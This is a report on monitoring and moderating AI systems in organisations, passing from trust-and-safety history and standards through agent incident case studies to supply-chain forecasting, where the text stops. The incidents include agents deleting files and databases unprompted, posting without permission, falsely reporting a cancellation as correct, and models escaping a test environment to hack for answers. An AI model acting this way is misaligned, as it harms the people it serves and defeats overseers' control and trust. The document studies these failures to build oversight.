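# Monitoring and Moderating AI Systems in Ordinary Organisations

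## What is trust and safety work, and what does it mean to do it for an AI system?

Trust and safety is the work of setting rules for conduct and content on a service, detecting breaches, acting on them, hearing appeals and reporting results. Online marketplaces and social networks developed it over about twenty-five years to deal with fraudulent sellers, harassment, spam and illegal material. Organisations that don't run platforms now face a related problem. Retailers, hospitals, banks, manufacturers and public offices give AI systems tasks such as answering customers, sorting applications, ordering stock and paying invoices. Someone has to decide what those systems may do, notice when they do something else, and correct it.

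In this report, a *provider* is the company that develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others. A *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. If a hospital buys an appointment assistant from a software firm, the hospital is the deployer and the firm is the provider. An *agent* is an AI system that works over several steps, using software tools to take actions such as placing an order or editing a file. A *run* is one task from start to finish, and a *trace* is the stored record of the run's inputs, outputs, tools called, data read and changes made. A reviewer reads a trace much as a moderator on a social network reads a reported post and the thread around it.

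### From eBay to a profession

The auction site eBay brought the phrase "trust and safety" into early use. Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, in *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, cite a 1999 press release for the company's "SafeHarbor trust and safety program", which offered customer support and easy access to escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. In 2002 eBay put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a "Rules, Trust and Safety" team, which worked to spot fraud before money passed from buyer to seller. The phrase referred to users' trust in one another and in eBay, and to keeping users from harm.

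Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to “Trust and Safety”*, is more critical of the same history. Pierre Omidyar, eBay's founder, wanted members to police each other, but Meg Whitman, who led the company as it grew into a public multinational, wanted a marketplace with central rules. Guarna argues that trust and safety reconciled the two by presenting corporate vigilance as the protection of users, which gave central control a moral justification. The criticism also applies to workplaces, because a trace of an AI system records the employee who used it, so a team monitoring the software can end up monitoring staff.

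According to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, by the field's professional association, TSPA, almost no technology company had a dedicated team before the early 2000s. Site administrators deleted comments and blocked spammers as they saw fit. Their decisions were inconsistent, and users often had no way to appeal. As social media brought far more public material, companies introduced specialist teams, automated detection and channels for outside complaints. They later added milder sanctions than removal, such as warning screens, labels, reduced visibility and blocks on single features. The 26 trust and safety leaders Deloitte interviewed for *Technology and Trust and Safety*, a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had teams ranging from 10 to 40,000 people.

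To see the working cycle, suppose a marketplace bans the sale of recalled child car seats. Policy staff write the rule, with examples of what it covers. Software scans new listings for the recalled model numbers, and buyers report others. A reviewer checks whether each suspect listing offers the seat itself or only a spare cover. If it is the seat, the company removes the listing, tells the seller why, and suspends the account of anyone who keeps trying to sell one. The seller can appeal to a different reviewer. Staff then count how many recalled seats they missed and how many harmless listings they removed by mistake. If the scan keeps flagging spare covers, they revise the scan or the rule and repeat the process.

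Appeals correct individual mistakes and reveal errors that the organisation's own checks would miss, because a wrongly removed listing looks like a success to the organisation. More broadly, Farzaneh Badiei of the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership (DTSP), an industry consortium, told Shane Tews in *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety* (2026) that a platform that pursues safety and ignores trust ends up taking content down arbitrarily, and people lose confidence in it.

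### The standard, and where its scope ends

DTSP began work in February 2021, according to the German internet industry association eco, and wrote down what its member companies regard as good practice. In June 2025 its text became an international standard, ISO/IEC 25389, *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025), through a procedure for adopting specifications written by outside bodies. The standard contains recommendations for an organisation's internal use, under five commitments, with 35 example practices.

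- Product development: the organisation looks for content and conduct risks while it builds a product. It might bring the trust and safety team into design meetings at an early stage.
- Product governance: it adopts rules by a process it can explain. Staff might keep an internal record of how they have interpreted each rule in past cases.
- Product enforcement: it carries the rules out. It might set response times that depend on how urgent and how widespread the harm could be.
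- Product improvement: it assesses its own processes and mends them, for instance by using risk assessments to decide where staff and money should go.
- Product transparency: it publishes its policies and reports on what it has done. It might notify the user whose content or conduct is at issue, unless the law or the need to prevent further harm rules that out.

All five headings make sense for an AI system in an office, but the text itself covers much less. ISO/IEC wrote the standard for organisations with a "public-facing digital product or service", and an agent that orders gloves and syringes for a hospital is not public-facing. The standard also defines "conduct" as the behaviour of users, and it leaves the risks of artificial intelligence to other documents, such as the ISO/IEC 42000 series on AI management systems. It is less clear whether the standard covers a shop's customer chatbot.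 The chatbot faces the public, and a note to the definition of "content" includes AI-generated material, but the clause on risks refers to content and conduct from users.

The size thresholds are also based on large platforms. An organisation with annual revenue under €25 billion and fewer than 10,000 employees on the products in question falls into the lowest of three size classes, and a service with under 100 million monthly users counts as low in volume. These classes help determine how deep a self-assessment should go, yet a regional bank and a village shop fall into the same one. A deployer can still use the structure of the ISO/IEC document, which is free, but it has to supply the rest itself.

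### From a user's post to a system's action

Whereas reviewers on a platform judge posts, listings and accounts, those at a deployer judge an AI system's outputs, such as letters, prices or summaries of patients' files, and its actions, such as payments. They judge these against a *conduct policy*, the organisation's written rules for what a given AI system may say and do. Timing matters more than on a platform. A moderator who hides a bad post an hour late still spares most of its potential readers, but an hour after an agent pays the wrong supplier, the money may be impossible to recover.

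A former member of Meta's generative AI safety team describes other differences in Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*. A chatbot composes its answer on the spot, so there is no existing post for moderators to take down. Social media teams had also learned to detect abuse by how it spread, because people who misspell slurs to evade a word filter cannot so easily disguise a coordinated burst of resharing. Most chatbot conversations involve only one person, so they provide little evidence of this kind. Agents probably provide more, because their traces show which tools they called, how often and for what amounts. If an agent that normally places five orders an hour places forty, that is a warning sign whatever the orders contain.

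Breaches also differ in their source, which may be a user, an outsider or the system itself. A clerk might ask an assistant to look up a colleague's salary. An outsider might plant instructions in material that the system will read, such as an invoice with hidden instructions for any AI that processes it to change the supplier's bank details. A chatbot might offer a refund that the company does not give, even though nobody has misused it. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) contrasts social media platforms, which amplified what users made, with advanced AI systems, which "generate, decide and act". Agents create more ways for the system itself to cause a breach. They can form sub-goals of their own, change plans midway and delegate work to other models, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*,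 a trade-press report on a risk framework of February 2026.

The remedy for a breach depends on its source, and the remedies platforms use on people are poorly suited to AI systems. Suspension works on people who want to keep their accounts, but an AI system has no account to lose. Adding a warning to its instructions changes its configuration, which may or may not change what it does next. A deployer can block an output, reverse an action, remove a permission or withdraw the system altogether. It can also install an *approval gate*, where an agent must wait for a person's consent before acting. The gate depends on that person, who may have *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The right to appeal also moves to whoever bears the result, such as a customer who didn't get a refund, a supplier whose contract lapsed or an employee whose request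 the system refused.

Trust and safety work for an AI system consists mostly of monitoring and moderation. *Monitoring* is collecting and examining evidence of what the system does once it is in use. *Moderation* is acting on that evidence, by blocking, holding, correcting or reversing an output or action, or by restricting or withdrawing the system.

An organisation that deploys an AI system normally controls only some of its safeguards. A Forum AI essay on chatbots divides safeguards for generative AI into checks on inputs, training of the model, and checks on outputs, and argues that most of the investment should go into training. (Forum AI sells evaluations of model behaviour and places its own work mostly in the training layer.) If that is right, it is a problem for a hospital or a wholesaler, which normally buys access to a finished model and cannot retrain it. The deployer can still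 limit which tools the system can call, which records it can open and how much it can spend, though an essay about chatbots has little reason to discuss these limits.

A *detector* is an automated check that flags possible breaches. It may be a fixed rule, a trained classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) or a language model acting as judge. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs in a month and 20 of them breach the conduct policy. *Prevalence*, the share of all runs that breach the policy whether or not anyone notices, is 2%. A detector flags 50 runs, and 15 of those are real breaches. Its *recall*, the share of real breaches that it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged runs that are real breaches, is 15 out of 50, or 30%. The other 35 flags fell on acceptable runs, so its *false-positive rate*, the share of acceptable runs that it flags, is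 35 out of 980, or about 3.6%. Even when this rate is low, most flags can be false alarms because breaches are rare. All of these figures can change because of *drift*, a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers, that can make the system less accurate.

### What there is to monitor

In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the fullest public attempt to map the monitoring half of the work, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define the post-deployment period as the time after an AI system enters "at least partial working operation", and monitoring as any measurement in that period, continuous or not, of the system and the components that interact with it directly. They leave out wider matters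 such as how fast the economy adopts AI. They focus mainly on generative AI but consider their ideas relevant to other kinds.

They began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories, for which they also asked three language models to sort the abstracts. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. (This makes 216 people, although they report more than 250 participants elsewhere in the document.) Nobody recorded the sessions, so two reviewers worked from notes to sort participants' remarks into themes. The reading list also grew to 87 papers. They ended up with six categories, which they admit overlap. The office examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from NIST.

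| Category | Question in NIST AI 800-4 | An office example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | A finance team checks each week that an invoice reader still picks out the right totals. |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | IT staff log how often the booking assistant times out on Monday mornings. |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | A manager looks at how much caseworkers rewrite the drafts an assistant gives them. |
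| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | An analyst searches incoming supplier emails for hidden instructions to an AI. |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | A records officer confirms that the chat tool deletes personal data on schedule. |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | A council compares refusals of housing aid across districts after an AI tool starts sorting applications. |

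The list shows what practitioners and researchers talk about, which helps in finding blind spots, but it doesn't show which kind of monitoring prevents the most harm. Workshop participants spent a larger share of their remarks on human factors than the papers did, while the papers covered security more. Someone who planned a monitoring programme from the literature alone might therefore pay too little attention to how staff use the system.

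NIST's definition also covers only measurement. Participants asked who should do the monitoring and, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Rao and colleagues list both as open questions, along with many barriers that practitioners reported. The platform cycle can help here because it assigns the steps after detection: somebody reviews the case, somebody has authority to act, and the person affected can contest the result.

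### Neighbouring functions

Most organisations already have people who look after software, so a new trust and safety function needs to do something they don't. Suppose a hospital requires a manager's signature on any order above €5,000. Its AI purchasing agent, told to get €8,000 worth of gloves in by Friday, places two orders of €4,000, and both go through without a signature. IT operations finds no outage. The cybersecurity team finds no intruder, since the agent used its own login and permissions. Quality assurance approved the agent before launch without testing a split order. Compliance may see no broken law, though an internal audit could find the pattern a few months later.

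A monitoring and moderation function would first check whether this run broke the conduct policy. It could hold the second delivery, ask the manager for a decision, and add a detector that sums the orders placed with one supplier over several days. Cryst and colleagues define trust and safety as the study of how people cause harm online, often by using products exactly as their makers designed them; their example is a threat sent through an ordinary messaging app. The glove order is similar, because the software allowed every step.

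Still, the overlaps are large. An instruction planted in an invoice is both a security incident and a breach of the conduct policy. Security staff close the route it used, and someone else has to trace and undo what the agent did in the meantime. Quality assurance can turn each confirmed breach into a test for the next version. Compliance identifies the legal duties that the conduct policy must reflect, and needs the records afterwards. IT operations keeps the logs and the off switch, and has monitored live systems the longest. Rao and colleagues note that by 2008 software developers were already converging on DevOps, a practice that builds automated testing and monitoring into the whole life of a program, and that a version for machine learning followed. They judge that those tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems require.

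Platforms also differ in where they place the work. Most of the leaders in DSIT's study worked in a department called trust and safety, and the rest reported through legal, compliance, finance, government affairs, information security or operations. About 58% said that a separate team or another part of the business handled fraud and product integrity. DSIT acknowledges that its 26 interviews cannot represent the sector.

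### Whether to call it trust and safety

Some practitioners want people working on AI safety to learn from trust and safety work on platforms. Vykhrest, who worked on digital safety at TikTok and directed trust and safety at the games company Rockstar, argues that many problems in AI closely resemble ones her field has spent two decades on, and that there is no time to relearn the lessons. She lists five lessons: put subject experts inside safety teams, build safety in from the start, disclose failures, prepare for unintended consequences, and involve the people a system affects. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* makes a similar case to companies that deploy AI, and describes responsible AI and trust and safety as "often-siloed" fields that should learn from each other. It focuses on consumer chatbots, which are the AI systems most like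 platforms. The term "trust and safety" is also starting to be used for AI in workplaces. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026*, for example, has a chapter on AI agents as "workforce counterparts".

Others classify the same systems differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats agents as a security matter, with responsibility shared along the chain from developer to deployer. The Berkeley framework that PPC Land reported on extends NIST's general framework for managing AI risk, which would place the work with a risk or responsible-AI team. The trust and safety field's own standard similarly refers readers to other standards for AI risk.

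All of these arguments draw on experience, and most recommend the arguer's own profession. Neither Vykhrest nor the World Economic Forum's article offers a case in which platform methods made a company's internal AI system safer. The case for borrowing those methods rests on the similarity between the two kinds of work, which is strong for written rules, review and graded responses but weak for sanctions and for signals from large numbers of users. An organisation with a capable security or risk team has little reason to create a new department just to call it trust and safety. However, that team will probably have less practice at telling people that a decision has gone against them and giving them someone to complain to who can change it, both of which platforms learned to treat as routine.

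## What has gone wrong when organisations handed work to AI?

Whether a deployer needs people to monitor and moderate its AI systems depends on how those systems fail in ordinary use and whether anyone notices. The most widely reported failures of 2026 happened at AI developers. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several, including two OpenAI models that escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, for the answers to the test. Few wholesalers or hospitals will set an agent a hacking challenge, but AI systems have also failed at everyday work, such as answering a customer, cancelling a flight or tidying a folder. Most accounts of these failures come from the press or from the people affected. The best documented is an airline's, because it went to a tribunal.

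### One wrong answer, given to anyone who asks

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. When Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, it replied that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, bought tickets at full price and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November.

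*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in the small-claims case that followed in British Columbia, shows how long the airline took to acknowledge the error. Moffatt corresponded with the airline over the winter and sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's answer on 5 February 2023. Three days later, 89 days after the chatbot conversation, an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

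The sum is small because it covers one customer. A clerk who misremembers a refund rule misinforms only their own callers, but a chatbot may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a similar question until someone corrects it. The decision doesn't record how many other travellers got the same answer as Moffatt. If 500 had, and each had an equal claim, the damages would have come to about C$325,000.

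Staff could probably have caught the error with a simple check. They could have asked the chatbot the most common refund questions, compared its answers with the policy page, and repeated the check whenever the chatbot or the page changed. The refund desk also had a clue within a week, because Moffatt's claim followed the procedure the chatbot had described. If the desk had passed refused claims to whoever maintained the chatbot, staff might have found the contradiction before Christmas.

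Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are now making businesses pay when chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy.

### A confirmation that didn't match the booking

Delta Air Lines gave its assistant, Concierge, more authority than Air Canada's chatbot had. Concierge mostly answered questions and tracked bags when Delta first tested it in the airline's app, but in 2026 Delta let it cancel trips and offer new flights during disruptions. On 3 August a passenger complained publicly about how it had handled her return ticket between New York and Los Angeles, bought with frequent-flyer miles. She had wanted to cancel the outbound flight and keep the flight home. According to *Delta's AI Told A Passenger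 Her Flight Home Was Safe*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing based on her screenshots, Concierge told her that it had cancelled the first flight and that the second "remains booked". Delta's refund receipt listed both flights, and all 32,400 miles had gone back to her account. Reservations staff reportedly said that they couldn't restore the trip and that a one-way ticket home would cost her nearly twice as much.

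This is one passenger's story, and the blog's explanation is a plausible guess. A return trip can be a single ticket with two parts, so keeping one flight may mean reissuing the ticket. Concierge, or the software that received its request, seems to have cancelled the whole ticket. The message to the passenger then described what she had asked for and left out what the reservation system had done. The blog also recounts how a Delta employee made the same mistake more than a decade ago, voiding a passenger's entire ticket.

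False reports of success are dangerous because they give people no reason to check. An error message would have prompted the passenger to phone the airline, but she was told that her flight was safe, and she might not have found out otherwise until she reached the airport if she hadn't read the receipt. Paul Cragg, chief technology officer at the security firm NormCyber, says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent sometimes takes an action nobody intended and then reports that the task went fine. He advises firms to log every action in a store that the agent cannot alter, and to check results against those logs. At Delta, this would mean reading the booking back from the reservation system before telling the passenger anything. A fixed rule could compare the flights she wanted to keep with the flights still on the ticket.

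The blog reported in June that Delta's marketing chief had said that Concierge had reached 5% of app users and that the airline planned to offer it to all of them the following month. Other things being equal, a fault that appears once a week at 5% of users would appear about twenty times a week at 100%.

### Deletions in a lunch break and in nine seconds

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes, and went to lunch. He came back to a message from the agent saying that it had deleted his finished syllabus for the autumn term and a set of class notes from 2023, and hadn't edited the notes he had asked about (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). The agent had access to far more files than the task required. Its report was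 accurate and Dropbox still had copies, so he got the files back.

A company called PocketOS fared worse in April 2026. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that Cursor, a coding tool, wiped the company's database in nine seconds. Cursor was running a Claude model, and Tom's Hardware adds that the agent hit an obstacle and, unprompted, deleted a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The backups were lost too. The agent violated its safety instructions, according to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on agent failures.

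No person could have read the trace and stepped in within nine seconds, so monitoring would have produced a good record of the loss but not prevented it. The checks that could have prevented it had to be in place beforehand: a login for the agent that cannot delete live data, an approval gate that the hosting service enforces, and backups under a separate login. RIAMO quotes Sergei Zhitinsky, founder of the firm Git in Sky, who says that a ban stated only in the conversation with a model is not a technical restriction. He recommends that the agent gather data and draft a plan, a person approve the plan, and a separate program carry it out.

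Speed also lets errors build on each other. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written on automated incident response, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. The PocketOS agent went on to the next step, where a person who hit an obstacle in an unfamiliar system would often have stopped to ask, giving a colleague the chance to object.

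Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a more recent case, in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, so the show could not air.

### When a person carries out the advice

Although Meta builds AI, its March 2026 incident could have happened at any company with an internal forum. An engineer posted a technical question on the forum, and a colleague used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted a reply without permission. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an employee then acted on the reply, and large amounts of company data became visible to engineers who were not authorised to see it. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, says that the data included user data and was exposed for about two hours.

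Meta found the problem itself and gave it the second-highest rating on its internal scale. The known consequences are the data exposure and a security review. Meta said that the data didn't leave the company and that nobody had misused it.

An employee changed the data permissions on the agent's advice. The agent needed only the ability to post, because the employee already had the authority to make the change. An organisation that lists only what its agents can do directly will therefore underestimate what they can bring about, because staff use their own authority when they follow an agent's suggestions.

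Meta's spokesperson pointed out that a human could also have given bad advice. 24 Chasa's *Голям теч на данни в Meta заради препоръки на AI агент*, a Bulgarian report of the *Guardian*'s coverage, also includes the view of Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist. He says that an engineer with two years' experience has a sense of what matters, what might break and what affects customers, while an agent lacks this unless someone states it explicitly, and even then the information can fade from its limited working memory. These points can both be true, and the same checks are sensible whether the advice comes from a person or an agent. A second person approves any change that opens sensitive data to more people, and a detector raises an alert when the number of people who can see a dataset suddenly jumps.

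### How common are agents, and how often do they fail?

Agents are now common in large firms, though many do modest work. Infosys, an Indian IT services company, and the advisory firm HfS Research surveyed 500 enterprises for a report earlier in 2026. Only 16% had deployed agents across the whole enterprise, and almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple, rules-based tasks (Das and Aryan, 2026, *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance*).

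Other figures suggest that agents are gaining authority. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that "action" tools, which edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Srikumar leads the AI safety programme at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and Nguyen is a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

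Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, commissioned the survey with the clearest definition of failure. Harris Poll questioned 685 chief information officers (CIOs) in eight countries for it in July 2026. An agent failed if it broke "business intent, policy or expectations" while staying within its technical parameters. According to Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge*, 31% of CIOs worldwide reported a failure that affected customers, finances, compliance or operations, and another 48% reported one that somebody caught first. The total is 79% if these near misses count as failures.

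In the UK, 53% of CIOs reported a failure that had an effect (Cawley, 2026, *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*). The British sample may be small, since an earlier wave of the survey, covered by SecurityBrief Asia, had 75 British respondents, all from large organisations. If July's sample was similar in size, the 53% represents about 40 people, with a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. The gap between the UK and world figures is wider than that, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it, but British CIOs may have been franker or have read the question more broadly. The number of agents doesn't explain it either. CIOs in the United Arab Emirates were the most likely to run more than 500 agents, but only 18% of them reported a failure with an effect, the lowest share of any country.

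Three other surveys from 2026 had different sponsors and asked different questions. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a survey by Salt Security. *Two Thirds of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Khumalo, 2026) covers one for Cequence Security. Economist Enterprise (2026) ran the third with support from Rubrik. All three sponsors sell security products.

| Sponsor | Respondents | What counted as a failure | Share reporting one |
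|---|---|---|---|
| Dataiku | 685 CIOs | An agent broke business intent, policy or expectations within its technical parameters, with a real effect | 31% (UK: 53%) |
| Salt Security | More than 380 security and technology professionals | A confirmed or suspected action in the past 12 months that nobody intended, expected or authorised | 49.8% |
| Cequence Security | 202 technology and security leaders | An agent acted outside its intended scope | 65% |
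| Rubrik | More than 800 business respondents | A "disruptive agent-related incident" | 98% |

The results range from 31% to 98% more because the surveys asked different questions than because the agents behaved differently. The figures are also percentages of organisations, not of runs. If an agent breaches the conduct policy on average once in 10,000 runs, a rate most managers would accept, a firm that completes 10,000 runs still has a 63% chance of at least one breach. None of these surveys measures prevalence, so a manager cannot use them to estimate how often the firm's own agent is likely to go wrong.

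Answers about control are a little more useful, because they concern what respondents can do and depend less on how an incident is defined. In Dataiku's survey, 10% of CIOs said they could reliably find and contain a misbehaving agent within one or two hours. According to *AI-Agent sprawl*, a report on the same survey in the Polish magazine Wprost, 68% of UK respondents said it would take more than a day, and only 49% had been able to reconstruct what a rule-breaking agent had done. In Salt Security's survey, only 17.5% of respondents said they could automatically stop an agent that began to behave unexpectedly.

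A count of actual cases avoids some of these problems. Cyera, a data security company, reviewed 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 in which agents caused damage without any attacker. RIAMO's summary also gives 137 cases with real damage, 65 of them through deleted data, but doesn't explain how that figure relates to the 188. One of the cases was an outage of about 13 hours after an internal agent at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, disabled part of a live environment. In nearly all the cases, the agent could use a command line or a code repository and did not ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands. The count gives no failure rate because nobody knows how many agents were at work over the same period.

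### The case for limits instead of monitoring

A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that organisations need a monitoring function. If most agents follow scripts, ordinary software testing covers much of what can go wrong with them. The Infosys and HfS report describes firms as choosing "reliability over reach", and only 12% of its respondents were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. On this view, companies are already doing the right thing by tightly restricting their agents.

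Limits also work whether or not the model follows its instructions. Cragg says an agent that cannot delete production data "won't, no matter how its instructions are worded". He would give each agent its own account, grant it permissions for one task at a time, and require a person's approval for deletions, payments, access changes and messages to outsiders. Amit Verma of the software firm Neuron7.ai told Das and Aryan that some actions can run directly, some should need confirmation, and some should never be available to the model. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI prefers several agents with narrow jobs to one with full access, to limit the harm from a wrong decision. Daniel Card, a security consultant, would go further and ask whether a task needs a language model at all.

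Monitoring has a mixed record. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs" of its agents' hacking and still failed to catch it. Even Srikumar and Nguyen, who want more monitoring, list serious drawbacks. A bank that logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call would find the storage and processing impractical. Anthropic found that checking a model's outputs in real time could add more than 20% to the cost of running it. Someone then has to review the flags. In cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, 71% of analysts report burnout. If few firms can stop an agent quickly, an alarm is of limited use to most of them, and the money might do more good spent on permissions.

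Srikumar and Nguyen reply that "constraints alone assume you can predict failures", and that monitoring exists for the failures nobody predicted. They agree that limits matter, and they think the burden of monitoring is manageable if organisations match it to risk, watching an agent that runs compliance checks on loans much more closely than one that summarises meetings. Anthropic cut the overhead of its checks from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier analysis only on what the light check flagged.

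### Testing both sides on the incidents

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild a mirror copy of a project. The existing script couldn't refresh the copy in place, so the agent wrote a clean-up script. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, which draws on a post the developer has since deleted, the script had a safeguard for linked folders, but it protected only the top level and missed the folders nested below. In 103 seconds the script deleted 48,218 files, including the version history that might have restored them. Whoever designs a safeguard has to anticipate the ways a failure could happen, and the agent's safeguard covered only one of them.

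But nobody needed to foresee the nested folders to limit the damage. If the agent had been able to work only on a disposable copy, or if the developer had kept a backup beyond its reach, the same mistake would have taken a few minutes to fix. The same goes for PocketOS and for Baude's syllabus. Anyone can see that losing lecture notes would be bad and that a page-numbering job doesn't require the power to delete, even if nobody could have guessed that the job would delete them. Srikumar and Nguyen's argument is strong against limits that block particular routes to an outcome, but much weaker against limits that rule out the outcome altogether. For deletions, the sceptics have the better case, since monitoring would have come too late every time.

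The two airline cases support monitoring. Delta could not remove Concierge's power to cancel flights without removing the service. An approval gate would have helped only if it had accurately shown the passenger what the system was about to do, and that description may have been what was wrong. Air Canada's chatbot caused harm only through its answers. Restricting it to quoting the policy page would have been a good limit for that topic, but to know which topics needed such a limit, somebody would have had to read its answers or listen to customers who had relied on them. In both cases the harmful action was of a kind the organisation wanted the system to take, so permissions could not block the bad runs without blocking the good ones. Dataiku's definition of failure covers this kind of case, which is a reason to take its 31% seriously despite the sponsor's interest in a high number.

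The two sides are harder to separate in Meta's incident. Tighter permissions for the agent might have kept its reply off the forum, but the colleague who consulted it could have pasted the answer in by hand. Requiring a second signature on access changes would have been a limit on staff, and it would have worked even if nobody had predicted that the bad idea would come from an AI. No such limit stopped the change, but noticing it within about two hours kept the exposure from lasting days.

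Cyera estimates that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of its 344 cases. This supports limits and approval gates, provided the person confirming reads the request properly. But public reports overrepresent the failures that limits handle best, because people notice a deleted database and tend to write about it. Wrong refund advice is less likely to become public, because a customer would have to keep a screenshot and spend months disputing a few hundred dollars.

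## What can go wrong when AI runs purchasing, stock and pricing?

Bad purchasing can go unnoticed for months, unlike a deleted database, which is obvious within hours. Suppose an agent that buys for a chain of garden centres orders 300 bags of compost one week, 420 the next and 250 the week after. Each order is within budget and goes to an approved supplier, and each trace contains a sensible reason, such as a sunny weekend. A reviewer who reads the traces one at a time would pass all three. But the supplier has to pay for an overtime shift to fill the second order, and then has nowhere to store the unsold compost when the third order is smaller.

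Delays make this harder to catch. Compost ordered in March may arrive in April, and staff may not find the surplus until a stock count in June. By then the agent has placed dozens more orders using the same poor forecast. The harm may never appear in the garden centres' accounts, because the supplier pays for the overtime and storage. The buyer finds out only if the supplier complains, raises its prices or drops the account. People who monitor a purchasing agent therefore need to look at series of orders as well as single runs, and need information from outside the firm.

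### How a small change in sales becomes a large swing in orders

Orders usually vary more than sales do, and the variation grows at each step from the shop back to the factory. Supply-chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect. A shop that follows an ordinary stock rule will produce this effect even without AI or mistakes.

Suppose a shop sells 100 cases of a drink a week. It forecasts sales by averaging the last four weeks. Deliveries take two weeks, so it aims to have two weeks of forecast sales in stock or on the way. One week it sells 120 cases. The four-week average rises from 100 to 105, and the stock target rises from 200 to 210. The shop orders 130 cases, 120 to replace what it sold and 10 to reach the new target. Sales then return to 100, and so do orders until the busy week drops out of the average, when the target falls by 10 and the shop orders only 90. A 20-case rise in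 sales has therefore raised orders by 30, then cut them to 10 below normal a month later.

Frank Chen and three co-authors proved a general version of this in 2000. If sales in one period are uncorrelated with sales in the next, and the shop uses a stock rule like the one above, then

variance of orders ÷ variance of sales ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

L is the lead time, p is the number of periods in the forecast average, and variance is the average squared distance from the mean. With L = 2 and p = 4, the bound is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The shop's figures match this, since the squared swings in its orders (30² + 10² = 1,000) are 2.5 times the squared swing in its sales (20² = 400). Real ratios are often higher, partly because many firms also keep a safety stock and change its size when sales look unsettled.

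If the shop's wholesaler forecasts in the same way and sees only the shop's orders, its orders to the factory will vary at least 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times as much as the shop's sales. Using a longer average, with p = 12, lowers the bound for one stage to about 1.4, but the shop then takes longer to notice a real change in demand. If the shop shares its sales data and the wholesaler forecasts from that, Chen's bound for the two stages together falls from 6.25 to 5. In experiments with people, Croson and Donohue found in 2006 that sharing stock information reduced the bullwhip effect but didn't eliminate it, according to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which repeated their experiment with language models.

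Besides forecasting, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) list batched orders, price changes and rationing as causes in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*. A firm may wait to order until it can fill a lorry, stock up during a promotion, or ask for more than it needs because it expects the supplier to cut every order.

### Language models in the beer game

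Teachers have used the beer distribution game since the 1960s to demonstrate the bullwhip effect, in which orders at the factory end of a supply chain swing far more than customers' purchases. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each week they decide only how much beer to order from the next firm up. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. Shipments typically take two weeks, and every player pays for unsold stock and late orders. People tend to forget the beer they have already ordered, and *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) describes them as panicking and hoarding.

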